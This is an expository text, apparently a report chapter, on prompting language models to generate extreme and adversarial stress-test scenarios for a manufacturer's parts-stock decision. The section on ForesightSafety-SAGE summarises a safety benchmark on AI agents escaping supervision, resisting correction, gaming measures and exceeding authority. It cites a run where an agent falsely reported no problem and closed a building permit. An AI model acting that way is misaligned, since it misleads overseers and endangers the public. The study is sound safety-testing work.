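The argument works only if "expected" means the same thing in both premises, but in Taleb's definition it refers to what a particular observer expects, while in the premise about models it refers to the patterns in the training text.

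There is direct evidence that a model's training text affects which events it assigns high probability. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model only on text published up to 1913 and measured its "surprise" at short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the description. It began to rise around the cutoff date and was higher for later events, but stayed roughly flat for a modern model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, ran a similar test on a model trained on pre-1931 text. In a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, they report that surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

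A weakness of this measure is that it reflects how much of a given year's record the model was trained on, according to *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model. Surprise also rose in other models trained on older text, whether or not that text stopped at the cutoff date. Even if the measure were reliable, the results would show only that later events had a lower probability, while the sceptic's argument depends on that probability being zero. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although some software removes the least likely tokens before sampling.

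*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people use language models so heavily that outputs too rare to appear in testing will turn up in practice. Suppose one run in 10,000 produces a certain kind of scenario. The chance of getting at least one is about 1 percent in 100 independent runs and 95 percent in 30,000. But someone would have to find it among the 30,000 outputs, and many of the other rare ones would be mistakes or nonsense.

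A better reply is that a likely sentence can describe an unlikely event. The model assigns probabilities to the text that could follow a given prompt. If the prompt asks for a severe disruption that most companies neglect, an export ban may be one of the most likely things for the model to write, no matter how rare export bans are.

A model can also combine events that no single document has combined. If its training text covers 50 causes of supply disruption, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and nobody has written about most of them. For example, customs officers might go on strike in the same month that insurers withdraw cover from the supplier's ships. Most groups of three would be coincidences, so the model needs to find a reason why the events would happen together.

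The sceptic is probably right about events that involve something absent from the model's training text. A model trained on text up to 1913 could in principle write a scenario for the war that broke out a year later, because it has plenty of material on Europe's alliances and armies to combine. A scenario involving the atomic bomb, which Barth and Schreft class as a black swan, would be much harder for it to write, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938.

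The premise about black swans is hard to sustain for events that had been written about but that decision-makers ignored. Anyone planning for 2020 could have read about SARS and H1N1. Barth and Schreft report that some commentators called COVID-19 a black swan and others a grey swan, while Taleb called it a white swan because he thought such an event was certain to happen eventually. By Taleb's own definition, it could still have been a black swan for a hotel owner who had never considered a pandemic. A language model trained on text up to 2019 would have had ample material for a pandemic scenario. The scenario would have been ordinary by the standards of that text, but the hotel owner would not have expected it.

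Udland (2014), in the Business Insider article *Nassim Taleb*, objects that an event can't be a black swan once someone acknowledges that it is possible. The article criticizes a bank's quarterly chart of "black swan" risks, which included the risk that Europe's economy might get worse. The criticism of the chart is fair, since every investor already knew about that risk. By the same reasoning, an export ban stops being a black swan for the managers once they have read the scenario and accepted that the ban could happen. It becomes a grey swan they can prepare for, which is the purpose of the scenario.

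### Matching a new event to an old one

A generator can lose this advantage if its design ties each new event to a past one. *RAG-Based Synthetic Scenario Modeling*, a 2025 research poster by Tasci, describes a system that turns a typed description of an event into artificial market data. The system converts the description and a collection of past events into lists of numbers, and picks the past event whose numbers are most similar. It then fits a hidden Markov model to market prices from that episode. This statistical model switches between a few unseen states, such as calm and turbulent markets, each with its own pattern of daily returns. The system uses the fitted model to simulate a new series of prices.

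When Tasci typed in a new Covid strain with a death toll in the thousands, the system matched it to the COVID-19 recession. The simulated returns stayed close to the real ones over 1,440 days. This shows that the system can reproduce the past episode, but a new strain could affect markets very differently once vaccines exist and governments are less willing to order lockdowns. Another of Tasci's example prompts is the start of a third world war, for which the system is meant to draw on how markets reacted to earlier wars.

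The search for the most similar event always finds something, even if nothing in the collection is very similar. If the manufacturer typed in an export ban, the best match might be a three-week port closure. The simulated disruptions would then last about three weeks, and six weeks of stock would seem plenty. Tasci acknowledges that the method assumes markets react similarly to similar events, and that it has difficulty reproducing the tails of the distribution. The difficulty with the tails is a serious fault in a stress test, because the tester needs those extreme outcomes.

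### Extremes that nobody described

Simulations with several interacting agents can produce an extreme outcome that nobody put in the prompt. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied three simulations in which the separate choices of language-model agents led to such outcomes. In the first, ten agents decided whether to work and how much to consume, and inflation became erratic. In the second, ten agents bought, sold or held a stock index, and the market became volatile. In the third, twenty agents liked, disliked or ignored posts on a social network, and opinion polarised.

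To find out which choices were responsible, Tang and colleagues replaced some actions with safe ones, reran the simulation and measured how far the risk fell. Because actions interact, the researchers averaged each one's effect over many combinations of the others. This average is called the Shapley value. Suppose a bank's purchase raises the risk by 2 units on its own, a fund's purchase raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 7. The bank's purchase adds 2 alone and 6 on top of the fund's, so its share is the average, 4. The fund's share, calculated the same way, is 3.

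A few agents usually accounted for much of the risk. In the market simulation, replacing the ten actions with the highest scores cut the final risk by 51 to 78 percent, depending on the language model, while replacing ten actions at random changed it by less than 10 percent. In the economic simulation, most of the risk had often built up well before the extreme event, while in the other two simulations it usually appeared just before.

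The manufacturer could simulate its suppliers, its shippers and the rival companies that buy the same part. A rumour of a shortage might lead every buyer to order double, which would empty the supplier's warehouse and leave the manufacturer without parts for 11 weeks. A manager who thinks of disruptions as external disasters, such as storms or bans, might never have considered one caused by every company making a sensible decision.

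Tang and colleagues count an event as extreme when a chosen measure of risk, such as market volatility, crosses a threshold set by experts. The simulation can therefore produce a surprising route to a crash, but someone chose in advance to look for crashes. The simulated traders can only buy, sell or hold, so they cannot cause the exchange to close for days, as New York's did after the September 11 attacks. Tang and colleagues also analysed only runs in which an extreme event occurred, so their results don't show how common such events are. Each simulation used one language model for all its agents, which may have made them act more alike than real traders would.

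### What the managers can claim

To find out whether a generator has surprised them, the managers can each write down, before reading its scenarios, every disruption they think the company should plan for. If a scenario is on nobody's list, and the managers then agree that it could happen and would be costly, it was outside their expectations. This result applies only to these managers, since a shipping insurer might have listed the same event.

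Generated scenarios cannot establish the worst case. Even if none of them involves a disruption of more than 12 weeks, a longer one may still happen, since generated scenarios are not observations. Concluding otherwise would be what Taleb's *Glossary* calls the round-trip fallacy, which is treating an absence of evidence for black swans as evidence that there are none. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, argues that black swans are inevitable even in a simple decision process if it has several steps and rare transitions, because new states keep being discovered.

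Taleb recommends making plans robust to errors instead of trying to predict better. Barth and Schreft give similar advice for the financial system, including buffers that can absorb many kinds of shock. Twelve weeks of stock will cover a ten-week stoppage whatever the cause, even one that the managers didn't think of and the generator didn't produce. The stock will not help if the warehouse burns down, a possibility that the manufacturer's loss function leaves out.

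## How models are prompted for extreme scenarios

The same language model can produce very different scenarios depending on the prompt. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two models write economic stress scenarios for the G7 countries, using 30 prompts for each country, and calculated each scenario's effect on an investment portfolio. The choice of prompt explained more of the variation in the results than the choice of country or the background documents added to the prompt.

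### The one-line request and early insurance practice

The quickest method is to name a hazard or a kind of loss and ask the model for an extreme scenario. People in the insurance industry were trying this by 2024. *Beyond our imagination* (Boyd and Rye, 2024), an article for the insurance broker WTW, uses Hurricane Katrina to explain the method's appeal. People knew before 2005 that the levees in New Orleans might fail, but catastrophe models left this out, so many insurers had taken on far more flood risk in the city than they realised. Boyd and Rye asked ChatGPT for a scenario in which a US earthquake leads to unforeseen insured losses. They found the answer coherent and plausible, and thought that few insurers were monitoring their exposure to such an event.

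WTW had a commercial interest in the result because it was developing prompts for its clients. Boyd and Rye also warned that models could invent implausible events and were poor at estimating losses. Models have since improved at simpler calculations. In Soleimani's 2026 runs, the newer of the two models, GPT-5.6-luna, correctly calculated the change from the baseline in every scenario.

A one-line request leaves the cause, the size of the event and its link to the decision up to the model. If the managers ask only for "an extreme disruption to our parts supply", the model may describe a blocked canal on every run, or a world war that would ruin the company however much stock it held. Verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several answers with a probability for each, can reduce this repetition, but the managers would still have to tell the model what they are deciding.

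Planners outside insurance now use language models too. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* reports on a survey of 167 practitioners, run with the World Economic Forum. Most of them already use AI to scan for signs of change and support scenario development, and a smaller group is trying it as a partner in designing scenarios. The survey reached people through foresight networks, so ordinary planning departments probably use AI less.

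### A full prompt for the parts-stock decision

The manufacturer's managers could use this invented prompt:

A prompt for a supply-chain scenario might give the model the role of an analyst writing for the managers of a manufacturing company, who must choose whether to hold 2, 6 or 12 weeks' stock of one imported part. The prompt includes the managers' assumptions that the supplier will stay in business and that a replacement supplier could deliver within 4 weeks. It also includes the facts the model needs. One supplier makes the part and ships it every week on a 5-week voyage. One other company, also a 5-week voyage away, makes a similar part, but the manufacturer's engineers need 14 weeks to approve a new supplier's part. Each week of stock costs 0.1 million dollars a year, and each week of standstill costs 2 million. The model must write one scenario in which the company receives no parts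 for 10 to 16 weeks. It chooses a cause (natural, political, commercial or technical), a place where it strikes (factory, port, sea route or border) and a reason why the company cannot quickly buy elsewhere. It then gives four to six events with week numbers and explains why each one leads to the next. The output also includes a title, the number of weeks without deliveries, the loss for each stock level, the assumption broken, the earliest warning sign and the weakest link. Finally, the model must recalculate the weeks without deliveries from the dates in the chain and the losses from the given costs, list any event that contradicts the facts, and mark every figure as given, calculated or invented.

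Assigning the model a role helps establish whom it is writing for. Without a role, the model may produce something closer to a news report or a thriller than a planning document. Soleimani's prompts cast the model as a macro-financial analyst, and *Crisis-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle corporate crises, uses the title "Lead Scenario Architect". The role may be the easiest part of the prompt to omit. Soleimani never ran the prompts without one, and none of the seven prompts in the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, a guide by two staff members, assigns a role.

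If the prompt omits the decision and its assumptions, the model will describe a disaster that would be bad for anyone, and the managers will learn little about how much stock to hold. The two OECD staff members spent about half of their available time on preparation before they started using AI. They defined the purpose of the exercise and listed the organisations they dealt with and the outside factors, such as elections, that they could not control. In their second prompt, they ask the model to list the organisation's main objectives so that they can correct any misunderstanding before asking for a scenario.

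Facts in the prompt stop the model from inventing details such as a second port or a spare supplier. They also supply the baseline needed to judge how far a scenario departs from the expected course of events. Soleimani's prompts, for example, included official projections of growth and inflation for each country.

Drivers are the factors that vary from one scenario to the next. If the prompt doesn't name any, repeated runs tend to produce the same few causes. Each of Soleimani's 30 prompts had its own theme, such as a cyberattack or a collapse in commodity prices. *Crisis-Bench* pairs an industry with a specific problem, for example a bank whose employees open millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets.

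If the prompt doesn't state a severity, the severity depends on the model. When Soleimani removed the range of magnitudes from the prompts, GPT-5.6-luna generated recessions that were 1.6 percentage points milder.

The causal chain lets a reader find the step that seems wrong. In one of Soleimani's scenarios, Canada's economy shrinks by 3.8 percent after losses on US corporate debt and technology shares. Inflation falls to 1.4 percent even though a weaker Canadian dollar makes imports more expensive. According to the scenario's explanation, the collapse in demand outweighs the higher import prices. Without this explanation, the fall in inflation would look like a mistake, and an economist would have no reasoning to dispute.

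Named output fields make scenarios comparable, let software read them, and can prevent misreadings. Soleimani required both the level of each variable and its change from the baseline, because a reader could otherwise mistake an interest rate of 3.6 percent for a rise of 3.6 points. In the Canadian scenario, baseline growth was about 1.9 percent and the change in the model's output was −5.7 points, which matches the fall to −3.8 percent.

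Having both numbers also lets the managers check the model's arithmetic. Soleimani used a separate program to redo the subtraction and found that the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, contradicted its own stated changes in 90 percent of cases. The managers should do the same check in a spreadsheet, since a model that has made an error may also approve it. Asking the model to run its own checks is still useful, because it then has to set out its figures and say which ones it made up.

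### An invented answer and where each part came from

This answer is also invented. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Field | Invented output | Supplied by the prompt | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The licence queue | Nothing | All of it |
| Cause | After a tariff dispute, the supplier's government requires a licence for every export of the part | The options "political" and "border" | The dispute and the licences |
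| Chain of events | Week 0: the last unlicensed shipment sails. Week 1: applications swamp the licensing office, which issues nothing for six months, so the company asks its engineers to approve the other maker's part. Week 5: the last shipment arrives. Week 15: the engineers approve the part and a replacement shipment sails. Week 20: it arrives | The other maker, the 14-week approval and the 5-week voyages | The queue, its length and the start of the approval in week 1 |
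| Weeks without deliveries | 15 | The range of 10 to 16 | The choice of 15, from the dates in the chain |
| Loss | 26.2 with 2 weeks of stock, 18.6 with 6 weeks, 7.2 with 12 weeks | The costs and the stock levels | The arithmetic |
| Assumption broken | A replacement supplier could deliver within 4 weeks | The assumption | The link to the approval time |
| Earliest warning sign | The government publishes a draft of the licensing rule | Nothing | All of it |
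| Weakest link | Air freight could bring the replacement parts in week 16 | Nothing | All of it |

The managers cannot use the 15-week figure to judge how long a real disruption might last, because they asked for 10 to 16 weeks. The answer is more useful where it combines two facts that the managers already had. They assumed that a replacement supplier could deliver within 4 weeks, although approval alone takes 14. If the engineers approved the other maker's part in advance, and that maker had parts to spare, the company could order the part in week 1 and receive it in week 6. The gap would shrink from 15 weeks to one, which even 2 weeks of stock would cover.

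The model's own checks missed the most doubtful figure, the six-month queue for a licence, which the model made up. All the sums are right, and air freight would shorten the gap to 11 weeks, but the scenario depends much more on the length of the queue. If the supplier got a licence in week 4, its next shipment would arrive in week 9. The gap would be 4 weeks, and 6 weeks of stock would be enough. The managers would need to find out how long real licensing offices have taken.

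### Combining drivers from a table

The prompt above lets the model choose the drivers. The managers can instead have a program go through every combination:

1. List a few values for each driver, such as four causes, four places and three reasons why the company cannot buy elsewhere.
2. Have the program list all the combinations, which in this case number 48.
3. Remove duplicates and combinations that cannot happen.
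4. Give the model one combination at a time and ask for a causal chain that connects its parts, or a statement that no such chain exists.

Scenario workshops have long combined uncertainties on a smaller scale. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that a workshop often picks the two drivers it considers most uncertain and combines them into four themes. Their own program covered six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair could be at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. Rules about which events could follow which, and a limit of five events, left eight possible outcomes.

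*ML-SceGen* (Xiao, Sun and Lin, 2025) combined a program of this kind with a language model to generate traffic scenarios for testing self-driving cars. When three cars enter a junction of three roads and each has two possible exits, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. Xiao and colleagues treated patterns with the same mix of turns as equivalent, which left four. A language model then changed details such as the cars' speeds to make each scenario more dangerous. The model sometimes returned invalid values, so a script replaced those with random numbers. This kept the simulation running, but the random values weren't chosen to make the scenario more dangerous.

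When the method fails, it typically produces a fluent story linking events that have no real connection. Letting the model answer that no chain exists helps only if it sometimes gives that answer. The table also limits what the scenarios can include. Abdelwahed and colleagues' scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage and the Red Sea diversions but missed the production stops of January 2024.

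### Transferring a disaster from elsewhere

A disaster in another place or industry can supply a mechanism that nobody would have put in the table. The managers choose a well-documented case and have the model remove the names and dates and reduce it to a chain of events. The model then replaces each event with its nearest equivalent in the manufacturer's business. Finally, someone checks whether each event would still cause the next.

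*CrisiText* (2025), which aimed to produce emergency warnings, includes a set of prompts that has a model rewrite records of attacks without dates, damage costs, motives or technical details, then list what remains as a chain of events. For stress testing, the motives and technical details are worth keeping because they help show whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

Suppose the managers start with Katrina. In outline, a storm struck, the protection that everyone relied on failed, and many insurers discovered that their risks were concentrated in one place. The manufacturer's protection is its stock of parts. If the stock sits in a warehouse beside the port where the parts arrive, one flood could close the port and ruin the stock. With 12 weeks of stock and a ten-week closure, the loss would rise from 1.2 million dollars to 21.2 million, not counting the ruined parts. With 6 weeks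 of stock, the loss would be 20.6 million, so the larger stock would be slightly worse.

Transfers usually fail when the two cases look alike but work differently. A bank run spreads because depositors who withdraw first get their money back. A model might turn this into a "run" on a parts supplier, with every customer demanding parts at once. The analogy holds if the supplier fills orders as they arrive, but not if it rations parts under long-term contracts.

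### Attacking a stated assumption

In this method, the managers list the assumptions their plan depends on, choose one and ask the model how it could turn out to be false within the year. They then ask what events would lead to that outcome and what would be the first sign that those events had begun.

The OECD guide similarly starts by having the model list objectives. One prompt then asks for changes among the organisation's partners and decision-makers that "could plausibly disrupt or redirect" those objectives. Another asks for the most surprising and impactful political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes. The user corrects and adds to each list before the model combines the items into four contrasting stories. Working in stages gives people several chances to correct weak ideas before a neat narrative hides them. The guide recommends using the results for informal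 internal discussion and says they would need thorough review before official publication.

When a model is asked for a scenario in which one of a plan's written assumptions fails, a poor answer only reverses the assumption. For example, "the supplier goes bankrupt" reverses "the supplier will stay in business" without explaining why a profitable supplier would fail or why nobody would buy its factory and keep it running. The method also misses assumptions that nobody has written down. The plan's managers would not think to list "the stock will survive the disruption", so it helps to have the model look for unstated assumptions first. A program can also search for worse scenarios by calculating the loss from each answer and asking the model for one with a larger loss.

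### Assigning expert roles

The managers can also give the model the same facts several times, each time in a different role: customs broker, port engineer, union negotiator and the supplier's banker. In each role, the model writes a scenario without seeing the others. In a separate prompt, the managers then ask how the scenarios could interact. For example, if the supplier is short of cash in the banker's scenario, the two-week strike in the union negotiator's scenario could be enough to bankrupt it. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) extends the idea to whole panels.

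Assigning a model a role can bring up material it would otherwise have left out, but doesn't give it any new knowledge. If one model plays four experts and all four say that a port could reopen within three weeks, their agreement carries less weight than it would among real experts, whose experience differs. When role prompts fail, they usually produce the same disaster in different vocabulary, such as a storm described first in an engineer's terms and then in a banker's.

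### Adding recent news

Retrieval can add events from after the model's training, such as last week's strike vote at the supplier's port. Soleimani's system added news as follows:

1. It collected up to 50 recent English-language headlines about each country's economy.
2. It converted each headline into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the headlines into 20 groups.
3. It put one headline from each group into the prompt, so that one big story could not fill the whole list.
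4. It saved the headlines, so that later runs would use the same ones.

Saving a copy of the headlines proved necessary because running the same news search a few hours later gave different headlines, even for the same period. Sorting them on a different type of processor also introduced rounding differences of about one part in ten million, and in a test a change of that size replaced four of the 20 selected headlines. Without the saved copy, a difference in results between two prompts might have been caused by different headlines.

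The news had little effect on the numbers in the scenarios, and the effect was measurable only when the prompt did not specify the size of the shock. The news may have changed the stories more, but Soleimani's main results are about the numbers.

News can help identify what triggers a crisis. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes SPOT, a system that uses language models to assess whether each financial news report from 2005 to 2026 describes an event that could harm the euro area's economy. Its developers argue that economists have become much better at measuring underlying vulnerabilities than at assessing the events that expose them. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) considers it more realistic to identify vulnerabilities and explain which types of shock could test the system than to predict exactly what will set off a crisis, or when.

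The manufacturer is vulnerable because it has only one approved supplier, regardless of what is in the news. If the prompt contains ten headlines about a port strike, the model will probably write about one. The managers have already read those headlines, so the scenario is unlikely to surprise them. They could run the prompt with and without the news and keep both sets of scenarios.

### Expanding a few human-written examples

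People can also write a few complete scenarios and have a model produce many more of the same kind. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, did this on a large scale to test AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. The decision under test was what an agent did when a task became risky. Jia and colleagues divided the risks into five categories with 16 subcategories:

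| Risk category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding people | Misreading a request; giving in to the user |
| Pursuing the wrong goal | Gaming a measure of success; harmful side effects; drifting from the original goal |
| Unreliable behaviour | Yielding to manipulation; trusting misleading information; accumulating errors in long tasks |
| Escaping supervision | Acting where oversight is weak; ignoring an order to stop; resisting correction; leaving no clear record |
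| Exceeding authority | Deciding without approval; gaining extra permissions; taking dangerous actions; setting off a chain of further actions |

For each subcategory, a written specification described how the failure happens, what the agent may do without permission, how someone might pressure it and how to judge the result. Human experts followed it to write seven complete scenarios. GPT-5.4 then used the specification and the seven examples to write 100 candidate scenarios.

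Claude Opus 4.7 scored the candidates' quality, and a program filtered them by fixed rules. The program removed weak candidates, limited how many could come from one field or resemble one another, and made sure the main ways of failing were still represented. It kept 60 of each 100. With the seven originals, that made 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in all.

In one scenario, an agent helps a city office process building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but the original records show it still needs another fire-safety inspection. GPT-5.4 plays an impatient colleague who wants the permit finished. In the run that Jia and colleagues describe, the agent looked up the records, reported that it had found no problem and closed the permit. The scenario relies on a wrong summary, a deadline and a tool that could do damage, rather than on a disaster.

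Two annotators rated 160 of the 960 generated scenarios for realism, correct labelling and suitable tools. In 95.9 percent of their judgements, all three ratings were at least "acceptable". The annotators were students with a background in AI, so they could judge whether a scenario made sense, but probably not whether a permit office works as the scenario describes. They also saw only scenarios that had passed the filter, so the figure does not measure the quality of the model's unfiltered output.

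Jia and colleagues ran 12 agents through every scenario twice, once after telling them they were trusted to work independently and once after warning them about safety. The agents behaved unsafely in 47.1 percent of runs on average. Two Claude models were below 10 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, was above 80 percent. The agents did worst when given misleading information, behaving unsafely in 77.9 percent of runs. The warning helped most models, though less against misleading information and the other kinds of unreliable behaviour. These rates don't measure how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to elicit unsafe behaviour.

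Jia and colleagues expanded their set of human-written scenarios into many more tests, but apparently not harder ones. Agents behaved unsafely in 53.6 percent of runs on the human-written scenarios alone, somewhat more than in the set as a whole. But when the researchers raised the limit on conversation length from four exchanges to ten in 180 of the scenarios, unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent.

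GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, applied the pressure and served as the main judge, so a blind spot in that model could affect every stage. Three other models gave mostly similar verdicts. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.4 less often, 78.1 percent of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 80 percent of the 160 runs they reviewed.

When this method fails, it is usually because the new scenarios stay too close to the examples. A limit on similarity can remove near-copies, but it cannot add a kind of failure that neither the specification nor the examples suggested. If all seven of the manufacturer's examples involved ships, a hundred new scenarios would probably cover many ports and kinds of weather but might never involve an export licence.

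## Searching for scenarios that make a chosen decision fail

Suppose the managers have provisionally decided to hold 12 weeks of stock. They can now look for adversarial scenarios, which are chosen because this decision would turn out badly in them, instead of asking for any severe disruption.

A scenario that ruins one organisation may do little harm to another. In *Siri, What's My Stress Scenario?*, Gil (2024) ran 1,000 automatically generated economic scenarios against four sample banks. One scenario, with rising unemployment and more consumer defaults, left the first bank with a liquidity ratio among the worst 1 percent of that bank's results. The same scenario was also severe for the fourth bank, but only moderate for the second and third. Gil's company sells scenario software, so the article has a commercial purpose, but the example shows why a search has to start from a specific decision.

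### Maximising the loss

Write S for the set of plausible scenarios. The search looks for the scenario in S that gives decision a the largest loss:

s* = arg max L(a, s), over all s in S.

Without the restriction to S, the search returns absurd catastrophes. In the manufacturer's formula, every week of disruption beyond what the stock covers adds 2 million dollars to the loss, so the worst case is always the longest disruption allowed. If the only limit is the length of the year, the worst case is 52 weeks, with a loss of 81.2 million dollars even for the largest stock. A language model told to make the loss as large as possible would soon propose a world war that closes every port. Capping the disruption at 20 weeks just makes the worst case 20 weeks, so the managers learn nothing from the search. The search becomes useful when s describes events in detail and the loss depends on how those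 events interact with the plan.

Searching for the largest regret also reduces the tendency to pick the most catastrophic scenarios. Compared with the best of the three stock levels, holding 6 weeks of stock has a regret of 7.4 million in a 10-week disruption and 11.4 million in a 12-week one. In longer disruptions the regret stays at 11.4 million, because each extra week costs 2 million with either 6 or 12 weeks of stock.

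### The reverse stress test

If ℓ is a loss that the managers could not accept, a reverse stress test has to

find s in S such that L(a, s) ≥ ℓ.

A reverse stress test looks for a scenario in S with a loss of at least ℓ, rather than the scenario with the largest loss. Such a scenario exists exactly when the largest loss in S is at least ℓ. Once the search finds one, it can stop trying to increase the loss and look for a more plausible scenario that still reaches ℓ.

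If the manufacturer could not survive a loss of 20 million, the formula shows that a disruption would ruin it after about 12 weeks with 2 weeks of stock, 16 weeks with 6 and just over 21 weeks with 12. The managers can then ask the generator what could stop deliveries for 22 weeks.

In a similar exercise this year, the ECB told euro-area banks to design geopolitical scenarios that would lower their CET1 ratio by 300 basis points. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. A bank with a ratio of 15 percent would have to explain how it could fall to 12. The scenarios had to be "severe but plausible", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test* (2026), and 110 banks took part. Banks often chose scenarios such as military conflicts and disruptions to supply chains and energy, according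 to the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL.

The ECB found that most banks translated their scenarios meaningfully into risk drivers. It also warned against comparing the exercise with the regular EU-wide test, in which all banks face the same scenario. Because the ECB fixed the loss in advance, the interesting part of each bank's answer is the scenario it chose to produce that loss. A bank that wants to look safe has a reason to choose a far-fetched scenario.

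*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an automated search for the most likely path to a failure. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance and a simulator works out how the system responds. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to aircraft software. The simulator outputs the probability of each step, whether a failure has occurred and how close the system came to one. The search program receives a higher reward for getting closer to a failure and for using more likely steps.

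Suppose the manufacturer has a 2 percent chance of a factory fire in any year, and a fire has a 10 percent chance of stopping deliveries for long enough to ruin the company. An export-licence rule has a 5 percent chance of being imposed and, if imposed, a 20 percent chance of doing the same. The chance of ruin is then 0.2 percent from a fire and 1 percent from the rule, so the search would rank the rule higher. But the manufacturer has no simulator to supply such probabilities, and a language model's guesses would be a weak substitute.

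### Two rounds of the loop

A language model can take part in a search through a loop of six steps:

1. **Generate.** The model receives the decision, the facts and the limits on what may happen, and writes a scenario with dates and quantities in named fields.
2. **Run.** A program feeds those fields into a simulator or cost model and works out what happens under the chosen decision.
3. **Score.** The program calculates the loss and records which events caused it.
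4. **Return.** The program adds the score and the explanation to the next prompt.
5. **Revise.** The model changes the scenario to increase the loss within the limits, or starts a new one.
6. **Log.** The program saves every version with its score, so that people can rerun it and the model can avoid repeating itself.

For the manufacturer, the simulator could be a spreadsheet with one row per week. It adds deliveries to the stock, subtracts a week's use and counts the weeks when the factory has no usable parts. The decision under test is to hold 12 weeks of stock. The managers limit any stoppage at the supplier to 10 weeks, so that the language model cannot increase the loss just by making the stoppage longer.

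In the first round, the model writes a scenario about a fire at the supplier's factory in week 0. The last shipment arrives in week 5. After production resumes, the next shipment sails in week 10 and arrives in week 15. The stock covers the 10-week gap, so the loss is only the 1.2 million that the stock costs. The program reports that the factory had two weeks of parts left.

In the second round, the model keeps the 10-week stoppage but changes its cause. Another customer finds a hidden defect in all the parts made during the past 13 weeks. Five weeks' worth of these parts are at sea and eight weeks' worth are in the manufacturer's warehouse, so the manufacturer has only four weeks' worth of good parts. The supplier takes 10 weeks to correct the fault, and no usable parts arrive until week 15, so the factory is idle for 11 weeks.

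| Round | Cause | Stoppage at the supplier | Weeks without usable deliveries | Usable stock, in weeks | Loss, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory fire | 10 weeks | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Hidden defect | 10 weeks | 15 | 4 | 23.2 |

The second scenario is not a reason to hold a smaller stock. With 6 weeks of stock, every part in the warehouse would be defective and the loss would be 30.6 million. As in the export-licence scenario, approving the other maker's part in advance would help much more. A replacement shipment in week 6 would cut the standstill to two weeks and the loss to 5.2 million, plus the cost of the approval.

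The original formula would have missed most of this loss because it treats every part in stock as usable. For 15 weeks without deliveries, it gives a loss of 7.2 million instead of 23.2 million. The spreadsheet gives the right answer only because someone included a column for usable stock. Even if the language model proposes a failure, the search will not favor it unless the simulator can represent it.

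### Refining a scenario or starting a new one

After the second round, the model could write ten more versions of the defect or look for a different weakness. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses fixed rules to make this choice. The paper tests how a simulated robot navigates a circular room, where it has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

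One language model wrote the layouts in batches of four. A second model criticised each layout, and the first revised it. Hodge and colleagues used two models because they had seen confirmation bias when one model criticised its own work. The simulator then ran the robot through each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or reached less than 75 percent of the tiles on average, the program prompted the model for similar layouts. Otherwise, it gave the model short descriptions of recent layouts and prompted it for a different kind of difficulty.

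The most damaging layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In 50 runs on one of these, the robot had 144 collisions and ran out of time twice. A revised version, meant to make the task more manageable, removed some of the obstacles near the start. Collisions fell to 89, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs and earned its lowest reward on any layout. Only running the simulator revealed that the revision had created a worse problem.

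Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles on the generated layouts. But the model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most it was allowed, while the random layouts often had fewer of both, so some of the difference may come from fuller rooms. Random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also noticed that the loop occasionally turned a difficult layout into an easy one.

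*ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding cases in which language models fail, makes the choice between refining and exploring with a formula instead of fixed thresholds. It favours types of test that have often produced failures and types that it has rarely tried. A standard rule of this kind gives each type the score

f + c √(ln N / n),

where f is the share of its tests that produced a failure, n is the number of those tests, N is the number of tests of all types and c sets how much the search values unfamiliar types. Suppose the manufacturer's generator has tried ten strikes, six of which caused heavy losses, and two customs problems, one of which did. With c = 1, strikes score about 1.1 and customs problems about 1.6. The program would try another customs problem, even though strikes have the higher failure rate so far.

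### Pairing a language model with another generator

*Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a neural network that generates traffic for testing self-driving cars, so the language model does not have to write the whole scenario. The network learned from recordings of real roads in Germany, Singapore and Boston. It turns a list of numbers, z, into the paths of several vehicles, so changing z changes how they move.

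The language model reads a description of the traffic and decides which dangers to emphasise, such as a short time to collision or a narrow gap between cars. It expresses this choice as weights wᵢ. A program then looks for

z* = arg min Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ(D(z)),

where D(z) is the traffic that the network generates from z. Each gᵢ measures one property of that traffic, and for the danger terms a lower value means more danger. If the model gives most weight to the gap between cars, the program adjusts z until one car cuts in close to another. The network is supposed to keep the movements realistic while this happens.

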